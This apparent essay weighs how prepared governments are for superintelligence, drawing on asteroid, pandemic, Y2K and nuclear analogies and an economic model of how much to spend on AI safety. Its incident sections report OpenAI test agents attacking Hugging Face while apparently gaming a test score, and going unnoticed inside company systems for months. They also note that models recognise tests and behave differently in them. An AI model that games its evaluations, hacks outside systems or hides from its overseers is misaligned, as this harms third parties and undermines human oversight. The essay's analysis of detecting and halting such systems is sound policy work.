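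Judged by the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, AI was the most neglected danger in 2025, but nuclear war is the most neglected on the 2026 figures. If the companies' own safety work came to another $1 billion, AI would receive nearly twice as much per point as nuclear war. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could therefore conclude that new money should go to nuclear war first, while someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad would still choose AI. Both conclusions depend on American figures, which leave out what other countries spend on preventing nuclear war and pandemics, and on forecasts made when AI was much less capable. If nuclear arsenals count as prevention, nuclear war is the least neglected danger in the table apart from climate change.

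An extra $1 million would enlarge the AI field of 2026 by about 0.05%, compared with 0.3% for asteroids and volcanoes. By the simplest version of the test, AI is therefore no longer an especially neglected use for a philanthropist's next dollar. The neglect is clearer among governments, which can give support that charitable research funding can't replace, such as signing treaties. The American centre has $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. No country has agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories.

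## Could governments cope if superintelligence came soon?

If a company built a superintelligence next year, its government would probably learn of it from the company. Britain's AI Security Institute might see signs of it beforehand, but only in the models that developers let it examine. The AI incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how well companies and governments would foresee, prevent, respond to and recover from something worse, although the systems involved were far weaker than a superintelligence.

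### Who would notice a dangerous jump?

The developer would have the first chance to respond. OpenAI rates the danger of its models under its Preparedness Framework, in which the highest rating is "Critical", and it set up a Preparedness team to work out whether a model could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI had dismantled this team, based on a Financial Times report that cited people familiar with the move. Constantin (2026) repeated the claim for The Next Web in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added OpenAI's denial the next day and admitted that she should have asked for comment first. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told her, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

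The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. Both accept that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and hacking. They disagree about whether those people still amount to a Preparedness team, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together, which would matter if a model were moderately good at several dangerous tasks. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does this. Outsiders can't easily check, and a government that relies on such a team has no say in whether the company keeps it.

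Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years but disbanded it within a year. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so his selection of evidence is one-sided.

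Outside testers may also examine a model too late. Bilge reports that some of the OpenAI agents behind July's attack on another company were taking a cybersecurity test and that many others were still in training. An institute that examines a model shortly before its release would miss what it did in the months before. Bilge adds that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any current model at recognising tests and appearing harmless in them.

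OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). According to Bilge, the agents had been communicating inside OpenAI's systems for months without the company noticing. The delay was longer for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where the access took place in June but the government learned of it only in September. These are only the cases that somebody noticed, so the typical delay may be longer.

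Delay matters most if a system can spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escaped AI doubled its number of copies every three days. After nine days, about the time between the start of the July attack and OpenAI's discovery, one copy would have become

2^(9/3) = 8

and a security team could perhaps hunt down all eight. After 90 days, closer to the Australian delay, the same formula gives 2^30, or about a billion. The AI would run out of computers long before then, but so would the people looking for it.

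### Who could halt it?

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that the company had already halted some internal work on a new model. These delays are expensive for a company in a close race, and they are good evidence that a developer can restrain itself when it is frightened enough.

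They are weaker evidence that it will do so next time. Bilge writes that under OpenAI's framework, the company should halt development if it builds a model with critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level. AFP reported that the company began rolling it out two days later. Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full hacking abilities. The company can therefore argue that its safeguards served the rule's purpose. But OpenAI wrote the rule, rated the model and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

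Governments have less practice at stopping AI. Britain had no law specific to AI when the House of Lords Library briefed peers for a debate in January 2026. Official guidance for British regulators says the ability to interrupt an autonomous system is vital, however safe the system seems, but the principles behind that guidance have no statutory force. Ministers might be able to use a power in a law written for other emergencies, but they would have to find it while the system was running. Some members of the US Congress want a dedicated "AI Kill Switch" law.

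Any legal power to halt an AI depends on control of the computers it runs on. If the system is in its developer's own data centre, one order to one company could be enough. If copies run on rented machines in six countries, the order has to reach every cloud company involved, and some governments may refuse to pass it on. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it.

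A government might also hesitate to use a working off switch. The House of Lords Library describes a passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI because its decisions are too fast or too complex to follow, or because competitors have automated the same work. A hospital that had let AI run its wards for five years might have no staff left who knew how to run them without it. Switching the AI off could kill patients straight away, and ministers would have to weigh those deaths against a danger that might not be real.

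### AI in Britain's risk register

The National Risk Register is Britain's main public list of emergencies and the open version of a classified assessment. Emergency services, companies and charities use it to plan. The government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and two days before Hugging Face told anyone about it.

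The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a register of 95 risks. Most of the planning concerns acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks. Officials describe a scenario for each one and score its likelihood and impact. They class AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assess it by a different method. The government also warns that AI makes cyber attacks, which are an acute risk, faster and easier to launch. The new entries for 2026 include attacks on data centres and water companies, but the guide names no scenario in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes.

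The 2023 register's warnings about AI concerned misinformation and economic competitiveness, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, has a broader chapter on frontier AI that covers fraud, lost jobs, biased decisions, bioweapons and an arms race between countries, but not loss of control. In nearly all these cases the danger comes from people using AI badly or from the economy adjusting to it.

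In February, an MP asked whether the next national register would include AI loss of control. The Cabinet Office minister replied in writing that the science department, DSIT, keeps a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This is better than nothing, but water companies and local councils plan from the national register, so they would have no scenario to use in preparing for a rogue AI.

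The government has a reasonable case for leaving the most extreme outcomes out of the risk register. Its planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes, and a county fire service can't do much about a superintelligence. Low probability is a weaker reason, because the register's lowest band covers risks with less than a 0.2% chance of happening, measured over five years for accidents and two years for attacks. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would fall in that band and the experts' in the next one up, though the periods don't exactly match.

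A much smaller event would also qualify for the UK's National Risk Register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register rates an attack on data centres as "moderate", with up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. An AI agent that did the same damage without instructions would qualify by the same standard. Such an agent is much easier to imagine after July.

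### Who would respond?

Britain assigns each kind of emergency to a lead department, which must ensure that response and recovery plans exist. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has had a Central AI Risk Function since 2023, would presumably lead on a rogue AI. MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said in October 2025 that ignoring AI's potential to cause harm would be "reckless", and that the service was thinking about systems that might evade human control.

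It is harder to tell what any of them would do in an actual emergency. When an MP asked what mechanisms coordinate preparedness for loss of control across government, DSIT's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), cited the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work. Both are meant to prevent loss of control, and the minister named no plan for responding to it. A secret plan may exist, but companies and foreign governments would have to carry out much of it, so they would need to know their parts.

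The British government commissioned RAND to study loss-of-control emergencies, and the report came out in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. It also recommended that developers have fixed procedures for raising the alarm and containing a system quickly, and that governments consider requiring them to report incidents. A year later, Hugging Face announced an attack without knowing whose AI was behind it, and Australia's government did not hear about its own case for about three months. A duty to report would have helped in Australia only if somebody knew earlier and kept quiet. Britain's October budget has since funded a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with rogue agents.

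Britain has a great deal of general capacity to handle crises. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the government has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023 and sent emergency alerts to about 500,000 people during storms in January. The government also ran Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, which brought together government departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners over three main days. Its early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. The government intends to hold another national exercise, on defending the country in wartime.

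Much of this would be useful if an AI system caused a blackout, because Britain prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share. This general preparation works less well against a threat that adapts. Unlike a flood, a hostile AI might respond to the government's emergency alerts by attacking the phone network that carries them.

In an AI exercise, officials would therefore have to practise decisions that a pandemic exercise doesn't cover. Suppose a developer rings DSIT on a Friday evening to say that one of its models may have copied itself to a data centre abroad. The evidence suggests a 60% chance that it has. The data centre also runs a bank's payments, and its owner wants a written order from its own government before shutting it down. Somebody has to decide whether to ask for a shutdown, and whom to ask. Rehearsing this once, even badly, would show officials which phone numbers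 and legal powers they lacked.

### What American law requires

The United States requires some of this planning by law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 directs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk (U.S. Code). PolicyRisk, a website that summarises the Act, lists deliberate and accidental harms from emerging technologies among the dangers the Act covers, a category that would include AI. The Act also requires an "enhanced catastrophic incident annex" to the government's emergency plans. FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of adding the annex (U.S. Code notes to the Act).

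RAND's 2024 assessment met the first duty, but it is not evidence that agencies completed the annex or the exercise. Neither should count as protection until FEMA can show that it has been completed. The deadline for the exercise is also weak, because the one-year period begins only when the annex exists. A late annex therefore delays the exercise without anyone missing that deadline.

An earlier version of the bill focused mainly on survival. *Senate Report 117-254*, by a U.S. Senate committee, describes a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs, working with states, companies and charities, and obtaining relief from allies. The strategy would also encourage households to get by without government help. Such a plan suits an eruption or a nuclear war, where the worst of the destruction may be over before relief begins. With a rogue AI, someone would have to stop the AI while others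 handed out food, and the strategy as described includes nothing about stopping it.

### What the incidents can tell us

The companies' defenders can point to what the companies did afterwards. OpenAI paused training and published a detailed account. It also let outsiders examine what had happened, which a company trying to hide its failures would not have done. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its own findings on 26 August, as did the safety group Redwood Research. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

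The failures also look like ones engineers can fix. According to Rep. Lieu's office, Meta disclosed a similar incident, in which a model it was developing hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly. People who regard AI as a normal technology would expect ordinary precautions to prevent most repeats. They may well be right about systems like those of 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face did limited damage.

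Defences that miss today's agents would probably miss much more capable ones too. According to METR, the agents that OpenAI failed to notice were chasing a test score and had no evident plan to stay hidden for good. It would be surprising if the same defences had worked against a system with such a plan. Even if the improved defences now catch every agent of the present kind, that will be little evidence that they could catch a superintelligence.

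OpenAI didn't expect the attack, however, so its defences in July are a poor guide to what it could do with a year's warning. Defenders will also have better AI to watch for intruders, which should help as long as they can trust it.

### What recovery would mean

Recovery depends on who is still in control after the emergency.

| Failure | What recovery would involve | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
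| An AI system damages a data centre or water supply | Repairs over days to months; lost data may take years to restore | Companies and emergency services |
| A weak AI system escapes | Finding and deleting every copy, then replacing machines nobody can trust | Security teams, with help from cloud companies |
| Public services come to depend on AI that nobody can supervise | Retraining staff and running services by hand in the meantime | Governments, if enough people still know how |
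| An AI system can resist being shut down | Regaining control before anything else | Perhaps nobody |
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nobody |

The repair times in the first row come from the British register's scenarios for cyber attacks, and an attack by an AI might take longer to recover from. After an ordinary attack, engineers restore their systems from backups. If the attacker had been inside the network for months, the engineers would first have to find a backup older than the intrusion, and they might have to rebuild the software they use to check it.

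There may be no recovery stage after the last two failures. If an AI took control, people could repair only what it let them repair. They might eventually get a chance to regain control, for example through a fault in the system, but no sensible plan would rely on that.

In the first hours of an incident, responders might not be able to tell an escaped AI that people could still delete from one they could no longer stop. Both might first appear as unexplained network traffic. Waiting for certainty is usually right with a suspicious network fault, because most faults are harmless and shutting down a data centre is expensive. But with a system that might become impossible to stop, certainty could come too late. Governments would therefore need to decide in advance how much evidence justifies a shutdown, and who pays if the alarm is false.

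## Are alien arrival, asteroids and pandemics good analogies?

Astronomers have already agreed to notify the United Nations once an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. People who compare superintelligence to an asteroid, an alien fleet or a pandemic want governments to take it as seriously. Whether the comparison supports them depends on five points. If a danger is certain to arrive, preparing for it won't prove unnecessary. If its date is known, planners know when they must be ready. People can avoid a danger they cause themselves, but they will be reluctant to if it also brings benefits. If outsiders can check the danger's probability, believers and sceptics have a way to reach agreement.

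| | Certain to arrive? | Date known? | Do people cause it? | Benefits? | Can outsiders check the probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens who announce their arrival | Yes, if the message is honest | Roughly | No | Possibly | Partly, by verifying the signal |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | No, 3.1% at most | Yes, to the day | No | No | Yes |
| Another pandemic | Almost, in the long run | No | Partly | No | Partly, from past outbreaks |
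| Year 2000 computer failures | The date was, serious failures were not | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by testing |
| A nuclear test that ignites the atmosphere | No | Yes, the physicists chose it | Yes | A working bomb, if the air did not burn | Not at the time, as the work was secret |
| Superintelligence | No | No | Yes | Possibly enormous | No |

By these tests, the nuclear case is the closest match. Alien arrival matches superintelligence on only one of them, its possible benefits, although it is the only other case in which people would face something smarter than themselves.

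### A message from space

The best-known version of the alien comparison is in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They imagined a superior civilisation announcing that it would reach Earth within decades. Humanity would "probably not" just tell the visitors to call on arrival, they wrote, but they thought it was treating AI in much the same way. Russell gave a more pointed version in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens in that version send an email giving 30 to 50 years' notice, and humanity's automatic reply says that it is out of the office.

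People know from the aliens' email that the aliens exist, that they are coming and roughly when they will arrive. Sceptics dispute the equivalent claims about superintelligence, and someone who thinks AI progress will stall sees no comparable evidence that it is coming. For those who do expect superintelligence, the comparison fairly shows that not knowing what a far more capable visitor wants is reason enough to prepare, since the aliens never say that they are hostile.

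The aliens in Russell's story say when they will arrive, but Russell is less sure when superintelligence will. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes him calling its arrival "inherently unpredictable" and giving his own timeline as, say, eighty years. A more faithful email would say that the aliens might come in eighty years or much sooner, and only if people kept building their spaceship for them. The original story leaves no room for people to decide not to build it. TIME makes a similar point about people's role, describing Russell as having spent the first half of his career hastening the metaphorical aliens' arrival.

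In *Intelligent Machines*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) compared Hawking's warning about AI with his 2010 warning that a more advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy us. Livio wrote that taking both seriously could imply that we should neither search for such civilisations nor try to build superior machines. But building a superior machine would create what Hawking feared, while listening for a signal doesn't bring a civilisation any closer.

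The four also assumed that people would prepare for real aliens. Scientists have agreed on some rules for first contact, but these are much less than a plan. The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, adopted principles for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in 1989, revised them in 2010 and replaced them in June 2026. Under its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), an astronomer who finds a possible signal should first ask other observatories to check it with different instruments. If they confirm it, the astronomer should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. Nobody should reply before international consultations through the UN and other broadly representative bodies.

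Those consultations still have no procedure, 37 years after SETI scientists first adopted the rule against replying. The Declaration leaves it to a separate agreement. Denning, Garrett and colleagues, who worked on the revision, describe the 1989 principles as a voluntary framework. The new principles do not cover people who broadcast messages before any signal has arrived, and they contain nothing about defence or what to do if aliens land. If the email came tomorrow, governments would have a non-binding rule against answering it and the promise of an advisory subcommittee, so Russell's out-of-office reply may be a better prediction than the "Probably not" of 2014.

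The principles do show that people can prepare, slowly, for an event that has no date and may never happen. The revision began with a task group in 2022, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), and involved more than 350 researchers, according to the Academy's press release. The researchers also agreed that a decision affecting everyone should not be left to whichever observatory makes the discovery. No such rule stops an AI company from switching on a superintelligence before consulting anyone. SETI scientists could accept their rule easily because they lose little by waiting, whereas a company that waits may lose money and its lead over competitors.

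### Tegmark's asteroid

Tegmark compared AI to an asteroid in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), an essay named after a satirical film in which people ignore an approaching impact. He writes that if half of all astronomers gave an inbound asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, we might expect humanity to rush to deflect it. A survey had found that half of AI researchers gave AI those odds, yet he saw mainly "denial, mockery, and resignation" in response. In the same project's 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave those odds varied with the wording of the question, and the highest figure was half.

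Most of the essay answers objections, each rephrased as a remark about the asteroid. Some people say "There is no asteroid", because human-level intelligence can exist only in brains. Tegmark replies that intelligence is information processing, which silicon can do as well as carbon. Others expect the asteroid to stop before it hits, meaning that AI will stay at the human level. He answers with I. J. Good's argument that machines at that level could design better ones. Still others say we will be fine even if it hits. He points out that people wiped out the West African black rhino because they were smarter and had other uses for its horns and habitat, not because they hated it.

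In each of these replies, the persuasive part is the argument about AI. The asteroid adds urgency but no evidence, so it will not convince a reader who doubts Good's intelligence explosion. It helps more against the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and job losses, because nobody would refuse to discuss a real asteroid on the grounds that it distracted from climate change. It helps least when Tegmark discusses benefits. In the film, some people want to keep the asteroid because it is valuable. Tegmark accepts that superintelligence could do enormous good if its goals were aligned with ours, whereas an asteroid impact offers no comparable benefit.

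The comparison also hides that "10%" means something different for an asteroid than for superintelligence. If half the world's astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of hitting Earth and many others gave it almost none, they would suspect an error in the data and observe it again. When the next alarming asteroid appeared, astronomers settled such a question quickly.

### What happened with 2024 YR4

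A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency and a group in Italy, calculated its orbit separately. Each estimated a roughly 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, gives the sequence of alerts. By 27 January, all three centres put the chance of impact above 1%. The following evening NASA notified the disaster agency FEMA, the State Department, the Space Force and White House officials of a potential impact, and its internal email included the words "This is not an exercise." On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network formally notified the UN's space office and the group of space agencies that advises on missions, the first time it had issued such a notice outside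 an exercise. The space office informed UN member states the next day.

Officials had set a 1% threshold for warnings years earlier, so they did not have to debate whether a 1.3% chance of impact was worth mentioning. Their notice to governments, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), estimated the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres and warned of blast damage up to 50 km away. The area at risk stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. The notice also put the chance that the asteroid would miss Earth at almost 99%.

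The estimate then rose to 3.1% on 18 February, which alarmed many people but was compatible with a safe outcome. In a simplified picture, the asteroid is equally likely to pass through any point on a line, and Earth covers part of that line:

chance of impact ≈ width of Earth / length of the line

Earth is about 12,700 km wide. If the line is 1 million km long, the chance is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once further observations put Earth beyond the end of the line, the chance falls to almost nothing. On 20 February the estimate dropped below 1%, and four days later the Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century, as Farnocchia (2026) reports in *Thermophysical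 characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*.

The asteroid tested the response half of the system much less. Space agencies consider planning a mission when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. This asteroid seemed to qualify, but on 5 February they judged it too early to recommend a mission and decided to wait for observations due by April or May. Waiting was sensible because they would have lost little time. But if the asteroid had faded from view before they knew whether it would hit, they would have had to wait until 2028 for another good look, four years before the possible impact. A NASA team later found that a spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025 to inspect the asteroid and perhaps deflect it, but the engineer who led the study said present technology does not allow such a fast launch.

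At the peak, the three centres put the chance of an asteroid impact at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave about the same chance of AI causing human extinction, though the asteroid threatened only a city. The astronomers worked from the same observations and laws of motion, and new data settled the question within a week, while the forecasters barely changed their estimates after months of argument.

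AI policymakers can follow this example by agreeing on a threshold before they need it. Nobody can calculate the probability that an AI will escape control, so the threshold would have to be something evaluators can observe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Astronomers also limited the harm from a false alarm by publishing the odds of a miss with the warning. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) described the episode as an invaluable chance to test its notification process.

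### Warnings before Covid-19

Pandemics are more like superintelligence than asteroids are in one respect, since nobody can say in advance when they will arrive. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking recalls experts saying for years that another pandemic would come, though they didn't know when. In September 2019, a board set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Britain had ranked pandemic influenza among its gravest risks and rehearsed for it in 2016.

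These warnings were accurate but general, so planners had to guess the details. Britain's official inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza. In October 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, but both then suffered heavily from Covid-19. They had scored well for their laboratories and written plans, but the index could not measure how well political leaders would use them.

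Some preparations did work. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed the law to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first Covid-19 test in early February 2020. Researchers had also spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing the messenger RNA technology used in several of the Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Both successes came from abilities that people could adapt to a new virus, which helped more than detailed plans for one particular virus.

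Attention to pandemics faded after Covid-19. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, less than five years after the first such vaccine. But the podcast guest's complaint that "we haven't done much more to protect ourselves" goes too far, given the Pandemic Agreement and Britain's large pandemic exercise.

This is a discouraging precedent for superintelligence, because even a disaster that killed millions did not lead to lasting preparation. South Korea's experience is more hopeful, since a small MERS outbreak frightened its government into building something useful. The AI incidents of 2026 could have the same effect. But preparing for MERS helped with Covid-19 because the viruses were similar. A superintelligence may not resemble the agents that broke into Hugging Face, in which case practice against them would help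 less.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had an exact date. In the 1960s computer memory was expensive, so programmers stored years as two digits, and many computers would read "00" as 1900. Newsday notes that the computer scientist Robert Bemer tried to raise the alarm in 1971, when there seemed to be plenty of time. Engineers could check for the problem by setting a test machine's clock forward and seeing what failed.

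The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on fixing the Y2K bug, and the world perhaps $300 to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?*. Very little then went wrong, though Medicare delayed some payments, a spy satellite system worked badly for a time and some credit card companies billed customers twice. Within weeks officials were defending themselves against charges of waste (Route Fifty, *Feds now find themselves defending success on Y2K*, 2000). One official claimed success in "achieving the objective of nothing happening", according to Nextgov (2007).

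The quiet New Year's Day of 2000 could not show whether the Y2K repairs had averted a disaster or the danger had never been serious, because people on both sides expected it. Better evidence came from places that had made few repairs. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* cites Russia, China and small African nations, which spent little and had few problems. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. He adds in a later piece, *Y2K*, that the consultancy Gartner had suggested about 30% of failures would come before 2000, yet 1999 passed without serious incidents. He thinks that, except in critical systems, it would usually have been enough to "fix on failure", repairing each fault as it appeared.

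Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared countries were not a fair comparison. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that these countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) adds that many of them made late repairs using what the early starters had learned, or temporarily turned their clocks back. Official records also understated the trouble. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international centre that collected them, although reliable news services had found many there.

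The committee judged the money necessary, but it was not neutral, having spent almost two years urging people to prepare. One of its findings supports Quiggin. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 indicated 0.001%, a rate at least 2,000 times lower. Most likely, repairs to the main systems of banks and governments prevented real trouble, and much of the other work could have waited.

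"Fix on failure" is a good policy when someone can still fix the problem after the failure. A company can correct a late payroll in January, but a loss of control over a superintelligence may not be correctable, so the case for waiting applies to AI's lesser harms and not to its worst ones. Y2K's known date also limited the spending. Australia's Treasury, which wanted a calmer response, pointed out that firms knew the timing precisely and could plan around it, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. People preparing for superintelligence have no known date on which they can stop.

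If the next few decades pass without an AI catastrophe, people will argue, as they did after Y2K, about whether precautions prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. The lack of a catastrophe will be consistent with both views. AI developers could make the argument easier to resolve by publishing how each model behaved before and after they added safeguards. Y2K engineers could likewise have published the faults they found on their test machines.

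### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider a danger they would cause themselves. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion might ignite fusion in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes how Edward Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others discussed fusion at a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942. That summer Teller also raised the possibility that a bomb able to fuse deuterium might also fuse the nitrogen in the air, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

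The question had a form that physicists could work with. A nuclear fire can spread only if

energy released by fusion > energy lost from the hot gas

over the same period. Bethe soon concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. Konopinski, Teller and a colleague, Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a report in 1946, a year after the first test. They found that energy losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, but they still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and rested on too little experimental evidence.

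Like building superintelligence, the test was a deliberate act by people who expected to gain from it, and the worst outcome they considered would have killed everyone. But the physicists could reduce the danger to two quantities, estimate both and see which was larger. AI developers cannot do this, because no equation links the way a company trains a model to the chance that people will lose control of it. Even good physicists can leave something out of an equation. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the lithium.

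The atomic bomb's designers made a serious argument before the test that it was safe, and the builders of a superintelligence should be expected to do at least as much. But the designers did not let outsiders check their argument. A small group accepted the remaining risk on behalf of more than two billion people, almost none of whom knew that anyone had considered it. AI companies publish more about their risks than the Manhattan Project did, but they still decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to run.

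## How much preparation is worth paying for?

To decide how much to pay for safer roads and cleaner air, governments estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent, put a value on preventing each one and compare the total with the cost. In a 2025 paper, the economist Charles Jones uses this method to examine how much society should pay to make advanced AI safer. He had asked in a 2024 paper whether the benefits of advanced AI justify the risk of extinction, but in the 2025 paper he assumes that somebody will develop it anyway.

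### The Covid-19 benchmark

Jones compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 1.3 million Americans and carried a mortality risk he puts at around 0.3%. People stayed at home and businesses closed, which cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP. Americans in effect gave up that income to lower their chance of death. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

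He treats this only as a benchmark. The pandemic was short, and 4% may not have been the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues used an early estimate of 0.44% for the death rate and calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid Covid-19 altogether. The comparison also leaves out a difference in evidence, since hospitals were counting Covid deaths every day, while the danger from superintelligence is a forecast.

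The value of a statistical life gives a firmer starting point. American agencies use about $10 million, a figure that economists derive largely from the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,000 a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed, they receive $10 million between them for one expected death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

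1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than the $85,000 or so that the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 10 or 20 years, it comes to roughly 5 to 10% of income. But that is the price of removing the risk completely, so it is a ceiling and not a budget. A 1% risk is also a hundred times larger than the risks these workers accept, and people may not value it at the same rate.

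### Jones's rule

Society should go on spending until another dollar of safety does no more good than another dollar of ordinary consumption. If c is consumption, x is spending on safety and δ(x) is the chance of extinction, the best amount satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

On the left is the wellbeing people lose by consuming one dollar less. On the right is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by V, the value of the life people would have left, and by β, which discounts it because it lies in the future. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c turns this into a more convenient rule:

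x/c = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 180 by dividing $10 million, the value of remaining life in dollars, by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

He then chooses values that he regards as low, a responsiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

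0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be right. A responsiveness of 0.01 is modest, since doubling the spending would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. In dollars, the same calculation is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 for each American and $330 billion for the whole country.

### The results of the full model

In the full model, responsiveness changes with the amount spent. The baseline is a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which Jones describes in his slides as a fall from 1% to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

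| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

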